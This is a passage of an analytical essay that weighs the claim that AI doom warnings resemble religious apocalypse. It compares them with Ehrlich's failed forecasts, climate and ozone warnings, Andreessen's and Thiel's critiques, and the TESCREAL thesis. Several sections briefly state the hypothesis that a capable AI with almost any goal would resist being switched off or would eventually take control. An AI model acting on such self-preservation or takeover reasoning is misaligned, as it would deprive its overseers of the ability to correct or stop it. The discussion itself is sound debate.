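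### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." When he died in March 2026, obituaries compared his forecasts with what happened. The forecasts below come from Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*, and a Los Angeles Times column, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026).

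| Ehrlich's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s together |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| World population drops to something like 1.5 billion by 1985 | It was nearly 5 billion in 1985 and is 8.3 billion now |
| American life expectancy falls to 42 by 1980 | It was about 74 in 1980 and is 79 now |
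| The US rations water by 1974 and food by 1980 | Neither happened |
| Even odds that England does not exist in 2000 | It does |

These errors are very large, and all in the same direction. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* defends him a little, arguing that the warnings were overstated but seemed plausible at the time. Drought had brought parts of India close to famine two years before the book appeared, and world population was growing faster than ever. But Indian farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat, and in 1968 they brought in a record harvest. Ehrlich underestimated how far improved seeds and fertiliser could raise harvests.

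Ehrlich wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so the forecast cannot be defended by saying that it frightened governments into preventing the famines. By Buber's distinction it was apocalypse and not prophecy, because it described an outcome that nobody could change.

Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 he bet that $1,000 worth of five metals would cost more, after inflation, in 1990. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet is weaker evidence than his famine predictions, because economists who later checked other ten-year periods found that Ehrlich would have won many of them.

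Ehrlich's mistake did harm. Such fears encouraged population programmes in which officials sterilised millions of people, often under coercion, according to the journalist Charles Mann, whom the Los Angeles Times column cites. When a leading scientific journal's tribute called Ehrlich a visionary, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that he had wanted to press India to sterilise men who already had what he considered enough children. People who warn about AI also ask governments for drastic measures, so the harm a false alarm could do belongs in the argument. It affects how much evidence one should want before acting, but it doesn't show that the alarm is false.

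### What the climate models projected

Climate scientists began publishing projections of global temperature around the time Ehrlich was forecasting famine. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared seventeen projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 or the end of each projection.

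A projection of this kind can fail in two ways. The physics may be wrong, so that the model warms too much or too little for a given amount of greenhouse gas. Or the physics may be right and the modeller may guess wrongly how much gas people will emit. The researchers therefore ran two tests. The first simply compared projected and observed warming over time. The second compared warming per unit of "forcing", the change in the balance between the energy the earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back. They expressed the result as the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide:

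implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling. On the first test, ten of the seventeen projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three too cool. On the second, fourteen were consistent. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The average was 0.69 on both tests.

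James Hansen of NASA published the best-known inaccurate warming projection in 1988 and presented it to Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, mostly because he expected greenhouse gases to build up faster than they did. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for this, his model agreed with observations.

A sceptic could fairly object that the second test is too lenient, since the public wanted to know how hot it would get. But even the first test gives a respectable result, without the consistent exaggeration that Crichton's account would lead us to expect. A better reason for caution is that several models from the 1970s got the temperature right partly by luck. They assumed that the air would warm immediately, without the ocean slowing it down, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide,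 and the two errors roughly cancelled.

The tests also cover only average temperature. They are good evidence that the planet is warming much as scientists said it would, but no evidence that civilisation will collapse. Hansen, whose model passed the second test, also used apocalyptic language, and Bruckner quotes him calling coal trains "death trains".

### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

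Part of Hansen's error arose because governments acted on a separate environmental warning. Among the gases he overestimated were the halocarbons, which include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators, and governments had just agreed to limit CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had argued that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and industry gradually replaced the chemicals. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

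Some warnings are self-defeating because people change course in response and prevent the predicted harm. Someone who judged the ozone warning only by its outcome would call it a false alarm, because the worst never happened, and would have to say the same of Jonah's warning to Nineveh.

Anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Supporting that claim requires evidence that people acted on the cause, and some way to tell what would have happened if they hadn't. The story of Nineveh fails the second requirement because the Bible offers no comparison, such as another city that ignored the same prophet. The ozone warning meets it fairly well. The damage had begun before anyone acted, aircraft measurements showed chlorine destroying ozone, and chlorine levels fell after the treaty took effect. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world that never regulated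 CFCs, and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

The year-2000 computer fault is harder to judge. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, but sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less and suffered little. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old custom-built programs and benefited from software that others had already corrected. Some faults got through. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented many failures of this kind, but the collapse of society that some people forecast was never likely.

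Warnings can also make the danger worse. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School draws nearly the opposite lesson from Jonah, that predicting people's destruction can make them more devoted. He argues that visions of AI catastrophe make the technology look powerful and inevitable, and persuade some people to build it first so that it ends up in the right hands. If he is right, the warnings could help bring about what they describe.

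### Whether demand for apocalypse exceeds supply

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War, people in the West have kept expecting technology to destroy civilisation, and that it never has, so "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

He describes a pattern in which intellectuals first identify, usually correctly, something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some then argue, on weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists spread the story without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest and move on to another danger, though no one has refuted the original argument. He thinks the weak step is always the one from "possible" to "soon", and that AI is the latest case.

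His cases look less alike when one asks why each catastrophe has not happened:

| Warning | What has happened so far | Why there has been no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Modern weapons would end civilisation (1920s and 1930s) | The war came, and civilisation survived it | People overestimated the weapons |
| Nuclear war | No war between nuclear powers has involved nuclear weapons | The condition has not been met |
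| Overpopulation | Food production outgrew population | The forecast was wrong |
| Exhaustion of raw materials | Most have become more abundant | Wrong so far, though some scenarios run to 2100 |
| Industrial pollution and ozone loss | Both have declined in rich countries or begun to recover | Governments regulated the causes |
| Global warming | Temperatures have risen roughly as projected | It is still under way, and the most extreme claims lack support |
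| Superintelligent AI | Nobody has built one | Unknown |

Only the first and third rows are clear failures. The years since 1945 provide little evidence of what a nuclear war would do. As separate evidence against nuclear winter, Landau-Taylor notes that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. But the wildfire smoke did rise high into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, which is one of the theory's requirements.

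Pollution is the most awkward case for him. He writes that the normal operation of industry was able to solve the problem, then adds that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements in the 1970s. Those laws followed years of alarm, so the episode looks more like a warning that worked than like an apocalypse that people got tired of waiting for. (A list of this kind can also never include a success, since nobody would be left to publish it.)

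The idea of demand is still useful. If people enjoy stories of technological doom, a story's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. But a lack of popularity may also be poor evidence against a danger. Experts worry a great deal about engineered pandemics, yet Landau-Taylor notes that these never attracted the same public interest, and suggests that they don't fit the story of an industrial civilisation destroyed by its own pride. He doesn't treat a prediction's fit with that story as a refutation, and tells readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

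Religious-sounding rhetoric has accompanied sound forecasts as well as failed ones. Landau-Taylor quotes a 1932 book by T. A. Rickard, a historian of mining, who feared that modern weapons would destroy civilisation as Nineveh had been destroyed, and who also alluded to Daniel and the Gadarene swine. Civilisation survived the Second World War. In 1998 Jerry Falwell, a Baptist television preacher, suggested that God might use the year-2000 fault to humble America. The fault was real, but the collapse that many of his listeners prepared for never came. Gore has compared the television news to a nature hike through the Book of Revelation, and temperatures rose about as fast as most of the models had projected. When Rowland was working out what CFCs would do, he told his wife that the research was going well but that it might mean the end of the world.

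## The charge from technology investors and the political right

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied to AI much of what Crichton had said about environmentalists. Andreessen helped write the first popular web browser and now runs Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests heavily in AI. That spring Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that AI could "go quite wrong", and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that Andreessen wrote his 7,000-word reply because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

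### AI wants nothing

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) begins his case against the doomers by arguing that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. He writes that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He calls the idea that AI could decide to kill us a "superstitious handwave".

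The warnings don't require AI to be alive, though. A chess program doesn't want to win in the way a hungry dog wants food, but it will reliably take an undefended queen, so its opponent should plan as if it wanted to win. The warnings concern systems that keep steering towards a result when circumstances change, and companies now sell AI agents because the agents do this. Andreessen's statement that people control AI also assumes that they will go on controlling it as it becomes more capable, which is the point in dispute. He compares AI to a toaster, but later in the same essay he predicts that it will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world".

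Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar at Baylor University who published an annotated copy of the essay, noticed a similar shift. Andreessen first says that every child will have an infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutor, but when he turns to the danger, he describes AI as only code, without feelings of any kind.

Part of Andreessen's argument survives these objections. Natural selection gave animals a drive to stay alive, and it is fair to ask why training should give a machine a similar one. People who fear AI answer that a machine wouldn't need the drive, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. That answer may be wrong, but Andreessen doesn't discuss it.

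### Tests and old panics

Andreessen next calls the doomers' position unscientific. He asks what hypothesis they are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. His own assurance that AI will not destroy the world is no easier to falsify than theirs. The question about the danger zone is the most useful of the three. AI companies have since published lists of capabilities they would treat as dangerous, with tests for them, although a test can only show that a model has reached some step on the way to catastrophe.

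He also traces the fear back to the myth of Prometheus, who suffered for giving people fire, and the story of Frankenstein, whose creature turned on him. He says every important technology since electric lighting has set off a panic that it would destroy the world, society, or both. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is also critical of alarm, but it contradicts this last claim. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse in the late nineteenth century, when trains, mass production and electric light were changing city life. People complained about these things, but few thought they would end civilisation.

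Andreessen's evidence comes from the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old predictions of harm from new technology. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever predicted such harm correctly and, if so, whether the archive includes those predictions. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. Given this concession, the history adds little to his argument beyond making the reader suspicious.

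### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen thinks AI has produced an alliance of the kind economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and criminals who sold illegal alcohol benefited from it. In his account of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe it threatens everyone's existence, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected their companies from start-ups and free, openly available models.

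He expects the bootleggers to win, as he says the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers demanded new laws so that no bank would again be too big to fail, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the biggest banks are now much larger. Whether or not he is right about the banks, established companies often adapt to rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so even a legislator who takes AI risk seriously should want to know which companies helped write an AI bill.

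But this argument is about regulation. Andreessen says the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, so the alliance could exist whether AI is harmless or lethal.

He says that impugning motives is not enough and promises to consider the arguments on their merits, but two pages later he returns to motives. He suggests that some people who build AI confess to its dangers because doing so makes their work sound important. He counts paid safety experts as bootleggers. The same standard would apply to fire inspectors and to investors in AI companies who argue that nobody should regulate those companies.

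### The cult

The last part of Andreessen's explanation is that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He thinks this accounts for how extreme the doomers sound, since they have no secret knowledge that would justify it and so must have worked one another into a frenzy. He links to a former insider's account of the groups around Yudkowsky, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about behaviour. But he relies mainly on Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, into which he inserts AI in square brackets.

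The method is easier to judge when applied to another case. In the 1970s, scientists and parents campaigned against leaded petrol because lead from car exhausts was damaging children's brains.

| Part of the definition | Andreessen's insertion | The campaign against leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| A coming transformation changes everything | The arrival of AI | Lead harms a generation of children |
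| Only dramatic events can change the world | Bans on AI, airstrikes on data centres | A ban on lead in petrol |
| A new, purified world follows | Bans on AI | Cleaner air |
| The believers receive their reward | Others admit that they were right | Others admit that they were right |

Nearly any campaign to stop something could fit Andreessen's version of millenarianism. The campaign against lead fits it about as well as concern about AI does, and the campaigners were right about lead. In real millenarianism, the dramatic event brings about the transformation that believers long for, but in Andreessen's version the event prevents it, and the purified world is the present one without a certain kind of computer program.

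The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently interviewed Andreessen, objected that Andreessen used the cult label instead of answering the technical argument. Jacobs agreed, though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He pointed out that Andreessen asked "Will AI Kill Us All?" and then mostly described the people who say yes. This is slightly unfair, since Andreessen did answer the question by claiming that AI has no goals, but he spent only a few sentences on that claim and several paragraphs on the cult.

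### Responsibility for violence

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that cults have trouble avoiding violence. In April 2026, on the day a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home, Andreessen posted a photograph of Charles Manson on X. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes the accompanying text, which held the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" morally and legally responsible for what their followers do.

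Two days later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and former partner at Andreessen's firm, made a similar accusation without the religious language. He wrote that doomers should look seriously at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

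US law does not support Andreessen's argument. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. Manson went to prison for directing his followers to murder people, whereas a forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone is not an instruction to do anything. The people who make that forecast have mostly told their readers not to commit violence.

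The moral accusation is stronger. Jordan Schachtel, whose essay appears in The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), asks what moral framework would allow someone who really expects extinction to do no more than write op-eds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone if development continues as it is, offers an answer in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He argues that high stakes do not make a bad strategy good, and that violence would be wrong even if it worked and would also discredit the cause. He complains that critics have set a trap by treating anyone who condones violence as dangerous and anyone who condemns it as not believing their own warnings.

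Andreessen's 2023 essay blurs the distinction between state enforcement and private violence. He accuses doomers of calling for physical violence, and has in mind Yudkowsky's proposal that governments enforce an international ban on large AI training runs, if necessary by bombing a data centre that breaks it. The proposal could be called reckless because it might start a war, but it concerns what states should do under a treaty, and most people who support armies and police do not support private firebombing.

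Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has often argued with advocates of a pause, makes a narrower criticism in the same roundup. He thinks the doomers' arguments are prone to stir up violence because they are made with such certainty, and that the doomers' condemnations of violence sound like the small print on financial advice. Mowshowitz accepts some of this, and wants people on his own side to stop calling AI researchers murderers.

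According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, Andreessen himself wrote in October 2023 that impeding the development of AI is a form of murder, because AI would save lives. If preachers are responsible for what their followers do, he would be responsible for anyone who attacked a regulator after reading his manifesto. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster development have already threatened their opponents using the same argument as Andreessen. It would be more sensible to hold neither side responsible for crimes it opposed, and to ask both to choose their words carefully.

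### Coxon beside Thunberg and Ehrlich

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 prompted many other conservative writers to make the charge. Issues & Insights opened its editorial with quotations from Coxon, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Paul Ehrlich, to make the point that someone is always predicting the end of the world.

The three cases differ more than the editors suggest. Coxon had reported what people who build AI believe could happen, and the editors turned this into a plain assertion that AI can kill everyone by the end of the decade. Thunberg's sentence came from a 2018 tweet sharing a news article that had garbled a Harvard chemist's remarks. Even the garbled version said that humanity had to stop using fossil fuels within five years to survive, not that anyone would be dead by then. Only Ehrlich made a forecast that has clearly failed.

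The editors also cite Jimmy Carter, who said in 1977 that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. They leave out his condition that oil consumption keep rising by 5 per cent a year. Consumption did not keep rising at that rate, partly because high prices and government policy led people to burn less oil. The editors also answer his claim about the whole world with a figure for American reserves.

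These critics have some reason for their general suspicion, because prominent people have exaggerated many dangers. A reader who has watched several predicted deadlines pass will want good evidence before believing in another. But a list of the worst predictions, some of them quoted only in part, doesn't show how often alarms turn out to be false.

Other conservatives also linked AI alarm to climate alarm. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* describes AI alarm as an elite boondoggle, with "new Jeremiahs" appearing just as the market for climate alarm collapsed. The column also calls climate campaigners Cassandras. Neither name suits people whose warnings are supposed to be wrong, because Jeremiah correctly foretold that Babylon would conquer Jerusalem, and Cassandra was cursed to be right and never believed. The political right is also divided over the threat from AI.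 The Spectator Australia published *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) a week before the Issues & Insights editorial.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and companies, made the fullest version of the charge. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him blaming the concern on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He calls it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult", and says that since the early 2000s, before the technology existed, it has predicted that AI would end humanity. He believes that it now dominates the AI laboratories, and that their researchers want to build a machine god while practical people want to use AI for jobs and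 American prosperity.

The point about dates deserves an answer, because a belief that came before the evidence can't have been a response to it, but that alone doesn't make the belief religious. Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs eleven years before anyone reported the hole in the ozone layer, and people admire them for warning so early. A harder question is whether Yudkowsky and his followers changed their minds when AI systems turned out differently from the ones they had imagined. Much of their early writing described a system that reasons from explicit goals, but the systems people built learned from enormous amounts of human writing. They say the danger remains because nobody can choose what goals such a system learns. Their critics suspect that they started with the conclusion and have since found new premises for it. Comparing the old arguments with the new ones could settle much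 of this, but Sankar doesn't attempt it.

The writer at Townhall concludes that Congress should deal with what AI can demonstrably do today. Fraud, deepfakes and hacking are real, and existing laws cover much of the harm. Dealing only with demonstrated capabilities would be a good rule if the dangers grew slowly enough for legislators to catch up, but not if a danger could no longer be stopped by the time it was clearly demonstrated. The two sides disagree about whether AI is like that.

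### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel, an investor who co-founded Palantir, is a Christian who thinks the Bible helps to explain what the doomers are doing, whereas Andreessen and Sankar call them religious to dismiss them. In the autumn of 2025, Thiel gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian tradition who deceives and rules the world shortly before it ends.

Thiel grants that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI might bring about Armageddon. He argues that frightened people will therefore look for someone who can stop these technologies everywhere, which only a world government could do. Such a government would have no rivals to restrain it, and nobody could escape to another country. In his account, the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising to prevent it. Thiel likes to cite Paul's first letter to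 the Thessalonians, in which people are saying "peace and safety" when sudden destruction comes upon them.

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) describes the result as a warning about a Luddite Antichrist. In recordings that reached the press, Thiel said that people in the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today it would be somebody who wants to stop all science. He named Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

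This argument is serious without the theology, and some of the people it targets had already made part of it. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes Hughes's survey of millennial belief, also has a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a totalitarian world government that lasts indefinitely. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions, so anyone who worries about other existential catastrophes should weigh them against the risk of tyranny.

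How much Thiel's worry about a world state counts against an AI treaty depends on what the treaty would require. Governments have limited nuclear weapons for more than half a century through inspections and agreements, without creating a world state. Yudkowsky and Soares want similar controls on the large collections of specialised chips that train the most advanced models, which is much narrower than stopping all science. But computers are getting cheaper and training methods more efficient. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on ordinary equipment, enforcement would require watching far more people, and Thiel's worry would be much stronger.

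The theology adds less. The verse about peace and safety doesn't mention the Antichrist or say who is making the promise. Believers have also identified Nero, Saladin, the popes and Napoleon as the Antichrist, usually while in conflict with them. The role would fit an accelerationist just as well, since in Revelation the beast's ally performs wonders and controls who may buy and sell. When Ross Douthat interviewed Thiel for the *New York Times* in June 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist might make good use of the surveillance and military technology that Thiel has invested in. Thiel said that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing.

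### The accelerationists' creed

Critics have called Andreessen's own writing religious. In October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Fortune (2023) describes as 5,200 words in fifteen parts, broken into short lines like a poem. It repeats "We believe" 113 times and calls AI a philosopher's stone, after the substance with which alchemists hoped to make gold and cure disease. It lists existential risk and sustainability as enemies, though Andreessen specifies that the enemies are ideas and not people. It ends by naming the movement's "patron saints". A writer at the Genetic Literacy Project called it more of a religious catechism than a manifesto, and the conservative blog PostModernConservative published a piece titled *Marc Andreessen's salvific theology & his demonology*.

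Counting how often Andreessen writes "We believe" reveals little beyond his style, since political parties write the same way. The content matters more, and it only partly resembles millenarianism. In his 2023 essay, he says people have a moral duty to develop AI and looks forward to a "material utopia" if machines ever replace all human labour. But he adds that we should be so lucky, and in the manifesto he denies that techno-optimists are utopians. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, told Religion News Service that Andreessen thinks AI will change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. By Cohn's criteria, Andreessen's hope is collective and earthly, but he doesn't expect perfection or a sudden transformation.

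Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, fits better. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, co-founded the movement. Its founders hold that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy, that this is why life and civilisation appeared, and that more powerful intelligence is the next stage. A 2022 statement of principles refers to following the "will of the universe". On an early website, quoted by Religion News Service, the movement professed "no affinity for biological humans" and promised to preserve "the light of technocapital".

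According to effective accelerationism (e/acc), history has a hidden direction that a few people have understood and everyone else should stop obstructing. This resembles what Buber disliked in the Marxists who trusted in the grand tendencies of history. The physics also can't support the duty that e/acc derives from it. A forest fire releases energy very quickly, but that isn't a reason to start one. But e/acc began partly as a parody of effective altruism, and some of its grander phrases are probably jokes, so treating every post as doctrine would mean overestimating how many people believe it.

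### What each side stands to gain

Andreessen's firm makes money when AI companies grow, so he benefits if governments leave them alone. Sankar's company sells the practical kind of AI he recommends. Large AI laboratories could gain from rules that keep out competitors, and many safety researchers would need new jobs if the public stopped worrying about AI. The Daily Wire treated Coxon's interviews as a pitch for government control of AI, and an opponent could treat Andreessen's essay in the same way, as lobbying against that control.

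Interests like these are a reason to check what someone says, particularly when the listener can't see the evidence, but they don't help us decide between two people who both have something to gain. What people say against their own interest is more informative, and Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested gives him some credibility. A weaker example is Andreessen's remark, on a podcast that his firm republished as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), that the messy reality of eight billion people will make change slower than either utopians or doomers expect. Investors in AI usually profit when people expect fast change, but slow change would also leave less reason to regulate the industry now, so the remark was only partly against his interest.

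## The charge from the left and from critical scholars

For a while in 2023, Andreessen described himself in his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList", a pejorative term that two critics of the AI industry had recently coined. These critics think he belongs to the same faith as the doomers, whom he calls a cult and contrasts with sensible people who want AI built.

Critics on the left and in academic AI ethics make three arguments, often together: that hopes and fears about AI share a disreputable origin, that warnings of extinction serve the companies that build AI, and that such warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. Each could be true even if the other two were false, and none is directly about whether AI could kill everyone.

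### Seven ideologies and one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the word "TESCREAL". Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She and Torres asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. Executives say AGI will soon bring utopia, for what *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute DAIR, calls the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars.

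Gebru and Torres published their answer in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argued that the goal came from seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym. Torres had described the movements a year earlier in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanism wants to use technology to give people far longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps new senses.
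- Extropianism was the name under which transhumanists first organised, around 1990.
- Singularitarianism expects the Singularity and wants to help bring it about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, which tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism, the movement that Sankar called a doomsday cult, applies similar reasoning to charity.
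- Longtermism treats the effects of our actions on the very distant future as a key moral priority.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists four things that Gebru and Torres think the movements share. They have common roots and many of the same members. They promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse. They hold discriminatory attitudes, visible in a preoccupation with IQ. They also have the backing of very rich people, including Musk, Thiel and Andreessen.

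Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's roots to eugenics. In their account, a first wave of eugenicists, beginning with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. A second wave appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation. They place the whole bundle in this second wave, and they see the attempt to build a superior machine as a continuation of the attempt to breed superior people.

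Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test whether a bridge or a drug is safe for its stated purpose, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems with a well-defined use. Many people who fear a catastrophe would agree with much of this, since they also complain that developers do not know what they have made.

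### The line from eugenics

Part of the descent is well documented. Julian Huxley, the early champion of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Galton hoped in 1904 that eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion". Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, both took part in the extropian movement when they were young.

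Effective altruism fits the family tree less neatly. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord started one of its first organisations in 2009 to persuade people to give a tenth of their income to relieve global poverty, an idea he took largely from Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine. But Ord had written a paper with Bostrom in 2006 defending the enhancement of human intelligence, so the two circles overlapped early. Torres relies on this kind of overlap, defining a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. By that definition, someone who buys malaria nets on an effective altruist's advice and reads LessWrong is a TESCREAList, even if they don't want to live for ever.

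There is also good evidence that these ideas reached the companies. Religion News Service quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google now owns. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits. It is difficult to say how much the ideology adds to that motive, because a machine that could do any office job would attract investors even if they had never heard of cosmism.

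Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL thesis is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. The researchers who named the field in 1955 already hoped to make machines simulate every aspect of intelligence, and Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. Both the goal and the fear therefore predate the extropians. Torres replied that whether the thesis is polemical is in the eye of the beholder, and that a racist and powerful movement is something to be upset about. This reply may excuse the tone, but it doesn't address the omitted history.

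Lazar also said that Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them, which he thinks is why few scholars have engaged with the thesis. Torres answered that the idea is still fairly new and that people use it more and more. Both explanations could be partly right, but neither affects whether the genealogy is correct.

Even if that is correct, a method's reliability can be checked without asking who invented it. Galton also invented correlation and regression. Ronald Fisher, another committed eugenicist, developed the randomised experiment and popularised the P value, which social scientists still report when they test a claim. People rightly examine both men's work for the effects of their racial views, but they still trust drug trials, which rely on randomised experiments.

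In the 1990s Bostrom sent the extropians' mailing list an email that used a racial slur and said black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised and repudiated the email in 2023, but Torres thinks he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Torres also points out that Bostrom once listed as a possible existential risk a future in which less intellectually talented people have more children, though Bostrom added that other developments would overtake this before genes changed enough to matter. This record is relevant to who should have influence over AI policy. It would also be a reason to distrust the same circle's forecasts about race or heredity, but it has much less bearing on whether developers can control what an AI system tries to do.

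### A clash of eschatologies

Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about AI and the future of civilisation alongside some of the movement's best-known thinkers. They now call themself an "ardent apostate". In Truthdig, Torres generalised from something like this experience, writing that atheists who missed the meaning and hope of traditional religion had invented a secular one, with a heaven that people build themselves.

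These critics draw fairly specific parallels with religion. In the beliefs they describe, technology will make people immortal, and those who die too soon can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. If there is no God, people can build one, and if the machine turns on them it will be a demon. Musk once said that AI developers were "summoning the demon". On this view, doomers and accelerationists have closely related beliefs, and Torres calls their dispute a "clash of eschatologies". Both want a civilisation that spreads across the galaxies, but they disagree about whether building a superintelligence soon would lead to that or to extinction. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres likewise attributes the caution of many longtermists to fear that a badly designed machine would ruin the utopia.

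A former believer knows how the belief feels, so their account is useful evidence about how some people come to hold it. It is weaker evidence about people with a different history, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades in mainstream AI research and became alarmed only in 2023, after seeing what language models could do.

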